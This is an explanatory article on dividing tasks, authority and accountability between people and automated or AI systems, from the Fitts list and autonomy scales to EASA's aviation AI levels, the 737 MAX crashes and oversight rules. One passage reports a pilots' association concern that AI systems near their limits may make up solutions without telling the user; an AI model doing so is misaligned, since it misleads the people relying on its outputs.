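# Dividing Work Between AI Systems and Human Operators as Autonomy Rises

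## How tasks, authority and trust are divided between people and machines

Function allocation is the division of tasks between people and machines within one system. It is part of human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment. Engineers and psychologists have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, at first for air traffic control and industrial plants, and more recently for robots and for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that plan and act with little supervision. The subject has remained relevant as automation has advanced because even a machine that acts alone works among people, some of whom set its goals, keep it running and answer for what it does.

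A home thermostat is one of the simplest examples of work divided between a person and a machine. The resident chooses a temperature, and the thermostat measures the room and switches the heating on and off. Authority, meaning the power to decide and carry out an action in a given task, is also divided. The thermostat can turn on the boiler at night without the resident's approval, but only the resident may change the target temperature. The resident also has to notice if the sensor slips out of adjustment, a job few people think about when they buy the device. The only sign is a cold room, and the thermostat may have worked faultlessly for ten years before then.

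### The Fitts list and its limits

An early attempt at a general rule appeared in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the American psychologist Paul Fitts. He and nine co-authors listed eleven ways in which either people or machines had the advantage. People were better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule), and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list. Engineers who take it literally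 automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the operator, the person who uses, supervises or assists the system while it works. A 1997 review of practice still found no method more widely used.

The obvious problem with assigning tasks by ability is that abilities change. Fitts and his co-authors wrote that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. In 1951 no machine could reason inductively, but machine-learning systems now do. Ability also varies from one hour to the next. A controller performs worse when tired, and a camera that sees better than a person in daylight may see worse than one in fog. Researchers therefore proposed dynamic allocation, in which a task moves to whichever of the two, person or machine, is free or better placed at the moment. A two-column list also has no room for tasks that both do well or that neither does well.

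In 2002, the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further, objecting that the whole approach rests on a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take over a task without changing anything around it. They argued that a new machine creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones its designers did not expect. They concluded that designers should stop asking who does what and ask how to make the machine a good partner.

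De Winter and Dodou reply that talk of partnership is hard to test and doesn't help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function. They treat the list as a rough theory of what designers do, and find that it fits, since machines collect data and hold the controls steady while people diagnose and plan. The list has fit less well since 2011, because AI systems now draft plans, choose their sources and find ways around obstacles, and so do a good part of the work it assigned to people. The question of who does what remains more useful than the list's answers. Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

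### Scales of autonomy

If a task need not belong wholly to one side, designers need words for the cases in between. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, supplied them while reviewing the remote control of underwater vehicles, whose controllers sit far from the arms and sensors that do the work. Their scale has ten steps, and each step is a level of autonomy: it fixes how much the system decides and does without a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later restated the scale, which runs roughly as follows:

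1. The person does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, and then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
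10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

Up to step 5, the computer cannot act without a person's consent. At step 6, it acts unless the person uses an override (the power to cancel or replace its action) within a limited time. From step 7, the computer has the authority, and the next few steps differ only in what it tells the person.

A single number is still too coarse to describe most systems. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each stage its own level of automation. At a storm barrier on a river mouth, for example, gauges can report the water level without human help, a computer can forecast the peak, a duty officer can decide to close the barrier, and motors can then move the gates. Every stage except the decision is highly automatic, and an average over the four would hide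 the most important fact, that a person makes that decision.

Designers had tended to give a task entirely to the person or entirely to the machine. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested a range of automation levels, including intermediate ones, in a dynamic control task. They argued that operators who keep part of the work understand the situation better and suffer less from being out of the loop.

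The scale best known to the public is the one for cars, maintained by SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers. At level 0 the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings to help. At level 1 the car controls either its steering or its speed. At level 2 it controls both, while the driver supervises constantly. At level 3 the car does all the driving under stated conditions, and the person may stop watching but has to take over on request. At level 4 the car drives within its operational domain, the conditions it was designed and approved for, and if something fails there it must bring itself to a safe state without needing a person to take over. Engineers call this the fallback; in other kinds of system the fallback may be an older method of control that resumes when the AI stops. At level 5 the car can drive wherever and whenever a person could.

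These levels mainly divide duties between the person and the car. The duty to watch the road passes to the car at level 3, and the duty to provide the fallback passes to it at level 4. Other industries have wanted scales that do the same, and the European Union's aviation regulator has drawn up its own levels.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment such as a web browser or a set of files. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that researchers grade an agent's autonomy by the agent's role, by the user's role, or by how much of the work the agent does alone, a method adapted from the driving levels. They also describe a scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental body, that covers only the moment of action. On this scale, the system only recommends an action, acts if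 a human approves, acts unless a human stops it, or acts with no human involved.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the fullest account of the user's side. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, who may be a person or another AI system. On this definition, autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a good deal if it runs unsupervised in the background. To illustrate this, the paper gives an agent one request (explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022) and varies only the user's role, keeping the model and tools the same.

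An *operator*, in a narrower sense than usual, is a user who plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, or completes lines of code. The user controls the whole workflow, and no suggestion takes effect unless the user requests or approves it.

A user acting as a *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent. For example, the user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. Both work from a shared record of progress, and the user can edit the agent's output directly or take over any part of its work at any time.

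When the user is a *consultant*, the agent plans and works for long stretches and asks the user for advice, such as which part of the literature to examine more closely. The user can pause the agent, comment, and request changes, but may not be able to take direct control or edit the output by hand, so the user's influence is more indirect.

When the user is an *approver*, the agent contacts them only when it cannot continue, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. The user can specify beforehand which actions require approval, then approve or refuse them. The agent displays its plan but does not wait for comments.

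The *observer* can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch. No other control remains.

When the user acts as an approver, Feng and colleagues worry that disengaged users will approve whatever appears in front of them, and that the agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to submit. They also point out that an agent that needs a user's approval to earn money is about as risky as one that can earn it alone, if the user can approve with a single easy click.

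### Whether autonomy is one scale

All these ladders assume that autonomy is a single quantity, but Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* that the word covers two different things. Self-sufficiency is a machine's capability to take care of itself. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside control, which depends on what people allow it to do. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. Their engineers permitted them to do less than they could, because a mistake would have had such serious consequences, and a sizeable team on Earth managed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. Over-trust is the reverse error, in which people give a machine freedom in a situation that exceeds its competence. A machine's competence also depends on the situation. A home thermostat that seems admirably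 autonomous in a living room would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica.

Critics also object to the use of levels at all. A mission consists of many functions running at once, and each may need a different division of labour. It is often unclear which of two arrangements is the "higher". Levels also describe how tasks pass between people and machines, which helps little with work they do together. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, had reached a similar view in 2012. It unanimously found the definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems and recommended that the department abandon the debate over them.

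Much of this criticism is right, and part of it was already acknowledged in the four-stage model. But it is a stronger objection to using levels to measure progress or to plan better machines than to using them to assign duties. A driver needs to know whether to watch the road, and learning that autonomy has several dimensions does not answer that. Feng and colleagues propose using levels in this limited way, to assign duties. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of them. This ties the level to a situation, a link Bradshaw's group found missing.

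Feng's group define autonomy by the freedom that designers give an agent, but their proposed test measures self-sufficiency, or how much help the agent needs. Evaluators would first run the agent without help, then with approvals, then with advice, and so on until it reached a set rate of success. A regulator would want to know both how much help an agent needs and how much freedom it has been given.

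Accountability is the duty to answer for an outcome, and no scale determines who holds it. Bradshaw and colleagues insist that only people bear responsibility for consequences and decide what authority to delegate. A person can therefore remain accountable long after the authority has passed to a machine.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which draws mostly on industrial process control and aircraft cockpits, explains why the operator of an automated system is in a worse position than its designers may suppose. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but leave them whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and designers give little thought to supporting the operator who does them. The operator's main tasks are to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.

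Taking over from an automated system requires manual skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a novice makes it swing above and below the target. Manual skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a novice. Knowledge fades too, and classroom teaching without practice does little to restore it. The operator also needs a feel for what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get this feel, but an operator who must take over immediately can't do that. By then the process has probably gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations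 would not have.

Monitoring an automated system is hard. Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A user who follows an agent's busy log has a different task, though not obviously an easier one. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require operators to keep a written record, but operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it can compensate no further. Managers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it makes them properly. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can judge only whether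 the outcome looks acceptable.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a process fails and how much it costs to stop. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so its crew need frequent simulator practice. Operators elsewhere might take manual control for a short period in every shift. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training has to teach general strategies as well as set responses. Automatic systems should also fail in ways that operators can easily notice. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in operator training.

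These concerns were not entirely new in 1983, but designers had taken up the Fitts report's list and mostly forgotten its warnings. De Winter and Dodou point out that the report urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose their manual control skills.

### Complacency and calibrated trust

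Automation complacency is the decline in a person's checking of a machine that usually works. Bainbridge, without using the term, wrote that operators do not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long period. Even a conscientious person can become complacent, because if a machine errs once in a thousand cases, 999 checks find nothing and each one weakens the habit of checking. Employers can make this worse. Bradshaw and colleagues cite a "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use every improvement to demand more work or faster work. The time that a machine saves is then no longer available for checking it.

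Relying too little on a machine can also hurt performance. In a 1980 study that Bainbridge cites, operators did worse when they had a computer to assist them, because they kept making the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer as well.

The aim between these errors is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. This is difficult mainly because reliability varies from one situation to another. Suppose a system is right in 99 per cent of ordinary cases and 60 per cent of unusual ones, and one case in fifty is unusual. Its overall reliability is 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.60, or about 98 per cent. A user who assumes 98 per cent reliability in every case will be nearly right about the ordinary cases but will trust the system far too much in the unusual ones, which may well be the cases the human was kept in the system to handle.

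Experience alone does not reliably produce such a match. Bainbridge quotes an observation from 1972 that people let the computer do most of the task assignment when workloads were light, and overrode it much more often when workloads were heavy. Designers also cannot keep people alert by making the machine fail on purpose, because operators would then stop trusting it.

### What people and machines must know of each other

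To trust a machine more in one situation than in another, a person must be able to tell the situations apart. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, argued that people and machines can coordinate only if each can predict the other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turned this idea into design requirements for robots. Observability means that each party makes the relevant parts of its status and its knowledge of the task and surroundings visible to the other. Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to rely on when planning. Directability means that each can influence what the other does, by a command or something as slight as a warning.

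Joint work fails if the operator cannot observe, predict or redirect the machine. An operator who cannot observe the machine does not know when it needs help, and one who cannot predict its next action cannot prepare for it. An operator who sees trouble coming but cannot redirect the machine can only watch. Johnson and colleagues find all three failures in a field study of scientists who worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not see the robot carry out its commands, so they could not tell what had caused a problem. Some of its decisions puzzled them, and some actions were outside their authority. Lassiter and Bent describe similar trouble among users of AI agents in a 2026 study. Some participants misjudged when they needed to take over, and hesitated to give instructions because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

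Johnson and colleagues warn that sharing too much information can do as much harm as sharing too little, and say designers should decide what to share, with whom, and when. The designer of a 2001 robot system decided what the robot would ask, whom it would ask, and what it would do if no reply came in time. As the robot navigated a terrain, it asked a person questions such as whether the objects ahead were rocks or whether it could drive through. If the person didn't answer in time, the robot made the decision itself.

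Three questions therefore apply to any system in which a machine acts with some freedom, whether it flies an aircraft or writes software.

A level of autonomy can specify who holds authority over a given function under given conditions. Accountability must be assigned to a named person or organisation, and it is worth asking whether they had any real power to change the outcome they must answer for.

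People and machines also have to divide the work of maintenance, which is everything that keeps a system fit for use after release: monitoring it, retraining and updating the model, rolling back to an earlier version when an update goes wrong, and keeping the operators in practice. Someone has to watch for drift, the loss of performance that can occur as conditions change from those the model learned from.

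Dividing work also requires deciding what people and machines tell each other. The machine may have to report its state, its limits or its uncertainty, and people may have to supply goals, corrections and facts that its sensors cannot detect. Each message needs a recipient with the time and skill to act on it, and a rule for what the machine does if nobody answers.

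## Aviation: European rules for sharing authority with AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the safety rules that manufacturers, airlines and air traffic services in the EU must follow. Autopilots have flown airliners under such rules for decades because engineers can trace what an autopilot does to a written requirement. They cannot do this for a machine-learning model, which learns from examples, so EASA has had to decide what other evidence to accept and how much a model may do without a pilot's consent.

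EASA has published a series of concept papers on AI that have no legal force but show applicants what they will probably have to prove. Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In it, the agency sorts AI systems into six levels, from 1A to 3B.

### Six levels, from assistance to full authority

EASA starts from the four stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, which run from gathering information to carrying out an action, and adds a measure of how much authority the user keeps. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The user may be a pilot, an air traffic controller or anyone else who uses the system in operation.

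| Level | Who decides | Who acts | What the person can override | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | The person, using information the AI gathers or analyses | The person | The AI makes no decisions | The person |
| 1B: human assistance | The person, choosing among options the AI offers | The person | The AI makes no decisions | The person |
| 2A: cooperation | The person, or the AI under the person's direction | The AI | Every decision and action | The person |
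| 2B: collaboration | The person and the AI, each for some decisions | Both | Every action | The person |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The AI | The AI | Selected decisions and actions, after an alert | Left open in Issue 02 |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | The AI | The AI | Nothing | Left open in Issue 02 |

At level 1A the AI improves what the person knows, and at level 1B it helps the person choose. A choice between two options is enough for 1B, so a system that proposes a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or correct belongs there. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit assistant, probably does too. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as helping crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its maker says the pilot still makes the decisions.

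At level 2A, the machine begins to act on its choices. EASA gives the example of an automatic landing. At the decision height, where a crew must continue or abandon the approach, the AI makes the choice, but the pilot can still climb away after it chooses to land. EASA therefore counts the pilot's authority as full, even though the machine may decide first. Level 2A also includes systems that only carry out the pilot's decisions, such as by setting up the aircraft for an approach. The boundary between levels 1 and 2A is less clear than the table suggests. EASA's overview says that the person performs all actions at level 1, but its detailed guidance allows some automatic action there and ignores it when assigning the level, giving more weight to who decides than to who carries out the action.

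A 2B system makes some decisions relatively independently, leaving the pilot with partial authority. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot on an aircraft with a reduced crew, which talks with the pilot in ordinary language and can renegotiate who does what. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), a paper from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation for European air traffic management, treats the boundary between 2A and 2B as the critical one. AI below that boundary is arguably just more automation, and today's civil cockpits have no systems above it.

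At Level 3A the AI has full authority, and the human operator steps in only when safety requires it. EASA gives the example of an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. The operator can still override the AI but has little reason to do so until the system issues an alert, so a failure that triggers no alert may go unnoticed. At Level 3B no person takes part in the operation.

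Authority starts to move to the machine at level 2B, but EASA holds the user accountable for the operation throughout level 2, as in current practice. A pilot at 2B is therefore accountable for some decisions the machine made, on the grounds that the pilot could have intervened. This is fair only if the pilot has a real chance of noticing a bad decision in time, and Bainbridge had explained four decades earlier why a person who mostly watches may not have that chance.

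The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving the machine that authority at all. In comments to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, the association insists that humans must remain the only decision-makers. It warns against rules that anyone could read as granting AI even limited operational authority. Taken literally, this would stop AI at level 1B, or at the simplest form of 2A, in which the machine carries out a decision the pilot has already made. Pilots would then keep both authority and accountability, but they would lose any benefit from a machine that can decide faster than an overloaded crew.

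### Which tasks the AI may hold, and which it holds now

EASA assigns each system one level, based on the most it can do, and tells applicants to assume the higher level if they are in doubt. The level does not change during a flight, so a pilot cannot use it to determine who controls the throttles at a given moment. EASA uses two other terms for that.

The *allocation scheme* is the set of tasks that the designers allow either the person or the AI to hold, and the AI may never act outside it. The *allocation pattern* is the set of tasks that the AI holds at a given time. For example, an AI that manages altitude might have access only to the flaps, the horizontal tail surfaces, the thrust and the autopilot's reference altitude. In cruise it may only watch and adjust the speed, while in the initial climb it may also control the flaps, the thrust and the aircraft's attitude (the angle at which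 it points). These are two patterns within one scheme. The designers fix the scheme at both 2A and 2B. They also set the patterns in advance at 2A, but at 2B the pilot and the AI can change the pattern during the flight.

EASA uses a descent to illustrate a 2B pattern. The pilot and the AI share the goal of managing the flight profile, and the descent is one large task under that goal. The AI is responsible for speed, so it controls the throttles and airbrakes. The pilot does not interfere with the throttles and is responsible for attitude and trim, the setting that keeps the aircraft steady without constant pressure on the controls. A task can pass from one to the other but may never belong to both at once.

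To see the reason for the rule, suppose that the pilot and the AI both control the thrust. If the aircraft slows, both may add power, making it accelerate too much. Both then cut back, and each keeps correcting for the other's corrections as if they were gusts of wind. Alternatively, each may leave a falling speed for the other to correct. In either case, an investigator would later struggle to establish whose decision it was.

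Tasks still affect each other even when each has a single holder. When the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft gains speed, and the AI has to close the throttle or extend the airbrakes to hold the speed steady. The pilot needs to know how the AI will respond, and the AI needs some sign that the pilot means to descend. The example is also slightly at odds with the rule that a level 2 user can always override the AI. The two are compatible if an override takes back the whole task, so that the throttles again have one controller. If the pilot adjusts the throttles while the AI is still managing speed, the throttles have two controllers, which is the fault the single-holder rule exists to prevent.

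### Why collaboration needs more communication than cooperation

EASA uses "cooperation" (2A) for a system that helps a person reach their own goal, and "collaboration" (2B) for a system that works with the person toward a shared goal. The agency writes that communication is "not a paramount capability" for cooperation but paramount for collaboration.

The difference follows from how tasks are allocated. At 2A, the pilot has learned in training which tasks the system takes and when. The system has to report what it has decided and done, but it and the pilot do not need a common picture of the situation and have nothing to negotiate. At 2B, a task may pass between the pilot and the AI during a flight. If the AI hands back control of the speed and the pilot does not realise it, nobody is managing the speed. The pilot and the AI also both have to detect when their pictures of the situation differ,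 since a plan that is sensible in one situation can be dangerous in another. EASA calls this shared situation awareness, while noting that an AI system has only a representation of the situation and no awareness of it.

HAIKU, the EU research project behind the EUROCONTROL paper, has built prototypes whose messages to operators can differ greatly. One assists a controller at a remote airport tower by carrying out repetitive tasks unless the controller vetoes them, so it needs to show its next action early enough for a veto. Another helps a crew choose a new destination when the weather deteriorates, weighing fuel, runway length and passengers' connections. The crew remain in charge but negotiate with the system, so it has to give its reasons and take in theirs. A third helps a single pilot through the startle response, a disruption of thinking that usually lasts about 20 seconds after a sudden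 event. It directs the pilot to the instruments that matter, and a long justification would take up the time it is meant to save.

### Explanations, errors and failures

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with the right detail and at the right time. The right detail and timing depend on who needs the explanation. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want to look deep inside the system to find causes, biases and the limits of the model, while a pilot wants to understand the system's action and anticipate the next one. EASA also lists building the user's trust among the purposes of an explanation, but an explanation should sometimes reduce trust. In a later, more balanced paper for a conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) warns that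 people may trust a system's outputs too little or too much.

An applicant has to list every kind of user who will interact with the AI system, with their roles, responsibilities, expected expertise and assumed training. The applicant then describes how those users and the system will work together in each scenario. The scenarios have to include degraded modes, in which the AI does not perform as it should. User representatives take part from planning to certification, and the applicant documents their involvement.

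The concept paper treats user errors and system failures separately. The design should make errors less likely, tolerate those that still occur and help the user discover them. When the system fails, it should diagnose the failure, give the user the relevant details, and suggest and support a remedy. The weakness is that a failing system may also misdiagnose its own failure. EASA partly allows for this by asking applicants to deal with any risk that remains where nobody can fully explain how the model works.

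Regulators do not cover everything that affects this work. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* sets out 165 requirements in eight areas. They extend to staff competence, well-being and an organisation's readiness for the system. The paper starts with the spate of accidents that followed when electronic displays replaced dials in the cockpit, in which automation played a part. Aviation learned many of its present requirements from accidents and incidents, but according to the paper, learning from experience is unlikely to keep pace with AI.

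### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX is the worst recent example of a machine with authority that its pilots did not know about. It was conventional software that followed fixed rules, not AI. It worked only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on one sensor at a time. If that sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail whose angle trims the aircraft. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals with the agreement of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

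On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, soon after it left Jakarta. The captain trimmed the nose up more than twenty times, and each time MCAS trimmed it down again. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false reading also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. Within days, regulators around the world had grounded the aircraft type.

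In EASA's terms, the stabiliser was part of the machine's allocation scheme, which the crew of the first flight had never seen. The pattern changed without any message to the crew. The captain and the software then had the same task at once and gave the stabiliser opposing commands, a conflict that the rule against double allocation is meant to prevent.

The second crash shows that telling pilots what to do is not enough. Boeing and the FAA had already told pilots to switch off the electric trim motor if the stabiliser moved by itself. The Ethiopian crew did switch it off, but at high speed they could not turn the manual trim wheel, probably because the force of the air on the tail was too great. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override has to work when people need it, and by then the aircraft may be in a condition that nobody tried in training.

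Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once per event and never commands more than a pilot can counter with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots flew the aircraft again. EASA's levels would not have caught the original fault, because they apply only to systems that contain AI. The crews lacked ordinary information about the system, and an applicant can withhold such information about any kind of machine.

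Part of the failure was poor change control. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but it did not update all of the certification documents. This kind of lapse is easier with a machine-learning model, because its behaviour can change with every round of training.

### Keeping an approved system fit to fly

Aircraft developers normally follow a V-shaped process, in which they make requirements more detailed down one arm and test against them up the other. This process does not work for a learned model, because nobody wrote requirements for its inner workings. EASA therefore adds *learning assurance*, the planned work by which developers show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough, generalises to unseen data and stays robust.

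Much of what has to be proved concerns the data rather than the program. The data must be correct, complete and representative. EASA's development process becomes W-shaped, with added steps for training the model and verifying what it has learned. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which develops a way to certify neural networks, uses an extended version of this process, citing earlier research that found the W-shaped process insufficient by itself for developing an AI system safely.

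"Representative" has meaning only relative to stated conditions, so the applicant defines an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed *operational design domain* for the part that contains the model. These cover conditions such as geography and weather, and the limits on one condition can depend on another. For example, an applicant might seek approval for a model that recognises runways in rain or at night, but not both at once. The domain guides the choice of training data before approval and sets the limits for monitoring afterwards.

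Monitoring has to work both during a flight and over months. In flight, the system needs to detect when its inputs are outside the domain, because a model gives an answer whether or not it has learned anything relevant. The European Cockpit Association has raised this concern, telling Halldale that AI systems near their limits may stop answering or make up solutions without telling the user. Over months, somebody has to compare records from many flights to see whether performance is drifting. EASA requires systems to record data for continuous safety monitoring and accident investigation. It also expects organisations to define measurable indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.

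EASA covers only AI models that are frozen at the time of approval, and it told Halldale that continuous learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments. Developers retrain the model away from the aircraft and introduce the update through a controlled and documented change. Configuration control, the record of which version of each component is in service, lets an airline confirm that the model in its aircraft is the one the authority approved. Air traffic management providers already follow a similar procedure when they change their hardware, software, procedures or staffing. They take the change through their own change management process and obtain the authority's approval for the whole change.

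Freezing a model keeps its approval meaningful, but a fault found in service then remains until somebody has retrained, checked and approved a replacement. In the meantime, an airline can narrow the conditions of use or switch the system off, and both remedies require a crew who can still do the work. The applicant's original assumptions about crew training therefore need maintenance as much as the model does.

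Organisations do most of this work. The manufacturer retrains and documents the system, the airline or air traffic service monitors its performance, and the authority inspects the evidence. Pilots supply much of the data, and their association wants it protected from commercial exploitation and punitive use, and available only with pilots' collective consent. Monitoring depends on these protections, because crews who expect their employer to use recordings against them have a reason to resist being recorded.

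### The draft rules of November 2025

EASA began to turn the concept papers into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's 2024 AI Act. Article 108 of the act ties those requirements to aviation law. The draft covers levels 1 and 2 and deals with assurance, human factors and ethics, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports.

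The proposal is deliberately general. A second notice will apply it to particular fields, such as aircraft design. Until then, manufacturers have a common framework but not the specific rules needed to enforce it. EASA decides how much evidence to demand based on both the system's AI level and the harm a failure could do. A low-level system in a critical function can therefore require more evidence than a more independent one whose failure would do little harm.

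The second scale also limits where learned models can be used. In Issue 02, EASA said it would at first refuse models trained on labelled examples at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which apply to parts whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. For models trained without labels, it would accept only level D, near the bottom of the scale. The draft rules keep the idea of a limit on criticality. Such a limit may do more for safety in the near term than any rule about oversight, because it keeps learned models out of parts where a pilot's failure to correct them would be fatal.

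EASA planned three months of consultation, and comments closed in March 2026. In September, according to Ryan, the agency's rulemaking system still listed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments. The second notice, planned for 2026, had not yet been published either. An industry committee run jointly by the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been writing a companion standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Its publication is planned for the end of 2026, according to workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems (*Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views*, 2026).

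### Proposed Issue 03 and the absent operator

While the rules for levels 1 and 2 were pending, EASA moved on to level 3. On 3 June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, the last issue in its current plan. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns actions by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. It also explores operations in which the user is remote or absent.

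Reinforcement learning changes what an applicant has to show. The agent generates its own experience by training in an environment, usually a simulator, so there is no set of labelled examples to inspect. The evidence is limited by the range of situations covered in training, including rare ones that a designer has to anticipate.

The new issue also describes what oversight could mean when nobody is in the cockpit. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, identifies two forms. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system sends an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human monitor. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Remote oversight fits that requirement if the alerts are good and the person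 has time to act. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with it, because one machine supervises another during the flight, and people exercised any judgment months or years earlier, when they designed and approved the supervising machine.

Another proposal would loosen a rule in Issue 02, which ruled out any reduction of the assurance level for AI components until there was more experience with them. According to mefby, the new issue would lower the requirement by one level for an AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A governance board at EASA would judge each case, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a rule based only on the accidents an AI might cause will exclude some systems that would prevent more accidents than they cause. But the applicant has to measure the benefit before the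 system has flown much, when there is the least evidence. EASA's answer is to let a system run in "shadow operations", collecting real data without controlling anything.

Accountability remains the hardest part. Issue 02 had said that the transfer of authority at level 3 would need special consideration of who answers for the outcome. Three months after the new issue appeared, EASA's paper for the Kuala Lumpur conference still left authorities to ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision or action in advanced automation. Each applicant could give a different answer. The airline, the manufacturer and a remote supervisor are all candidates, but the supervisor is the weakest because they may see nothing until an alert arrives. The same paper says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that authorities should ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal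 operations.

The ten-week consultation on the proposed issue closed on 12 August 2026. EASA still called the document a proposed issue in September, when its AI conference in Cologne held sessions on reinforcement learning and advanced automation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* shows how developers are working in the meantime. It still uses Issue 02 as its main reference because the new issue renumbers the objectives and could change.

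Approval of the highest levels may be a long way off. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, and expects to approve 3B systems only in 2050. If his account of the agency's expectations is right, the pace of adoption will depend much more on certification than on what the machines can do.

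### What aviation professionals accept

EASA also surveyed aviation professionals across Europe in 2024 and 2025. The survey presented eight hypothetical uses of AI and measured how comfortable respondents were with each, how far they trusted it and whether they accepted it. EASA (2025) reports an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7, which it interprets as cautious optimism. About two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario.

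The second figure is more useful, because an average slightly above the middle of the scale could come from people who are lukewarm about everything. Most respondents rejected at least one use, which suggests they were judging particular uses, much as EASA does with its levels. However, they had not used the systems, and their answers may be a poor guide to how closely they would check one after a thousand uneventful flights.

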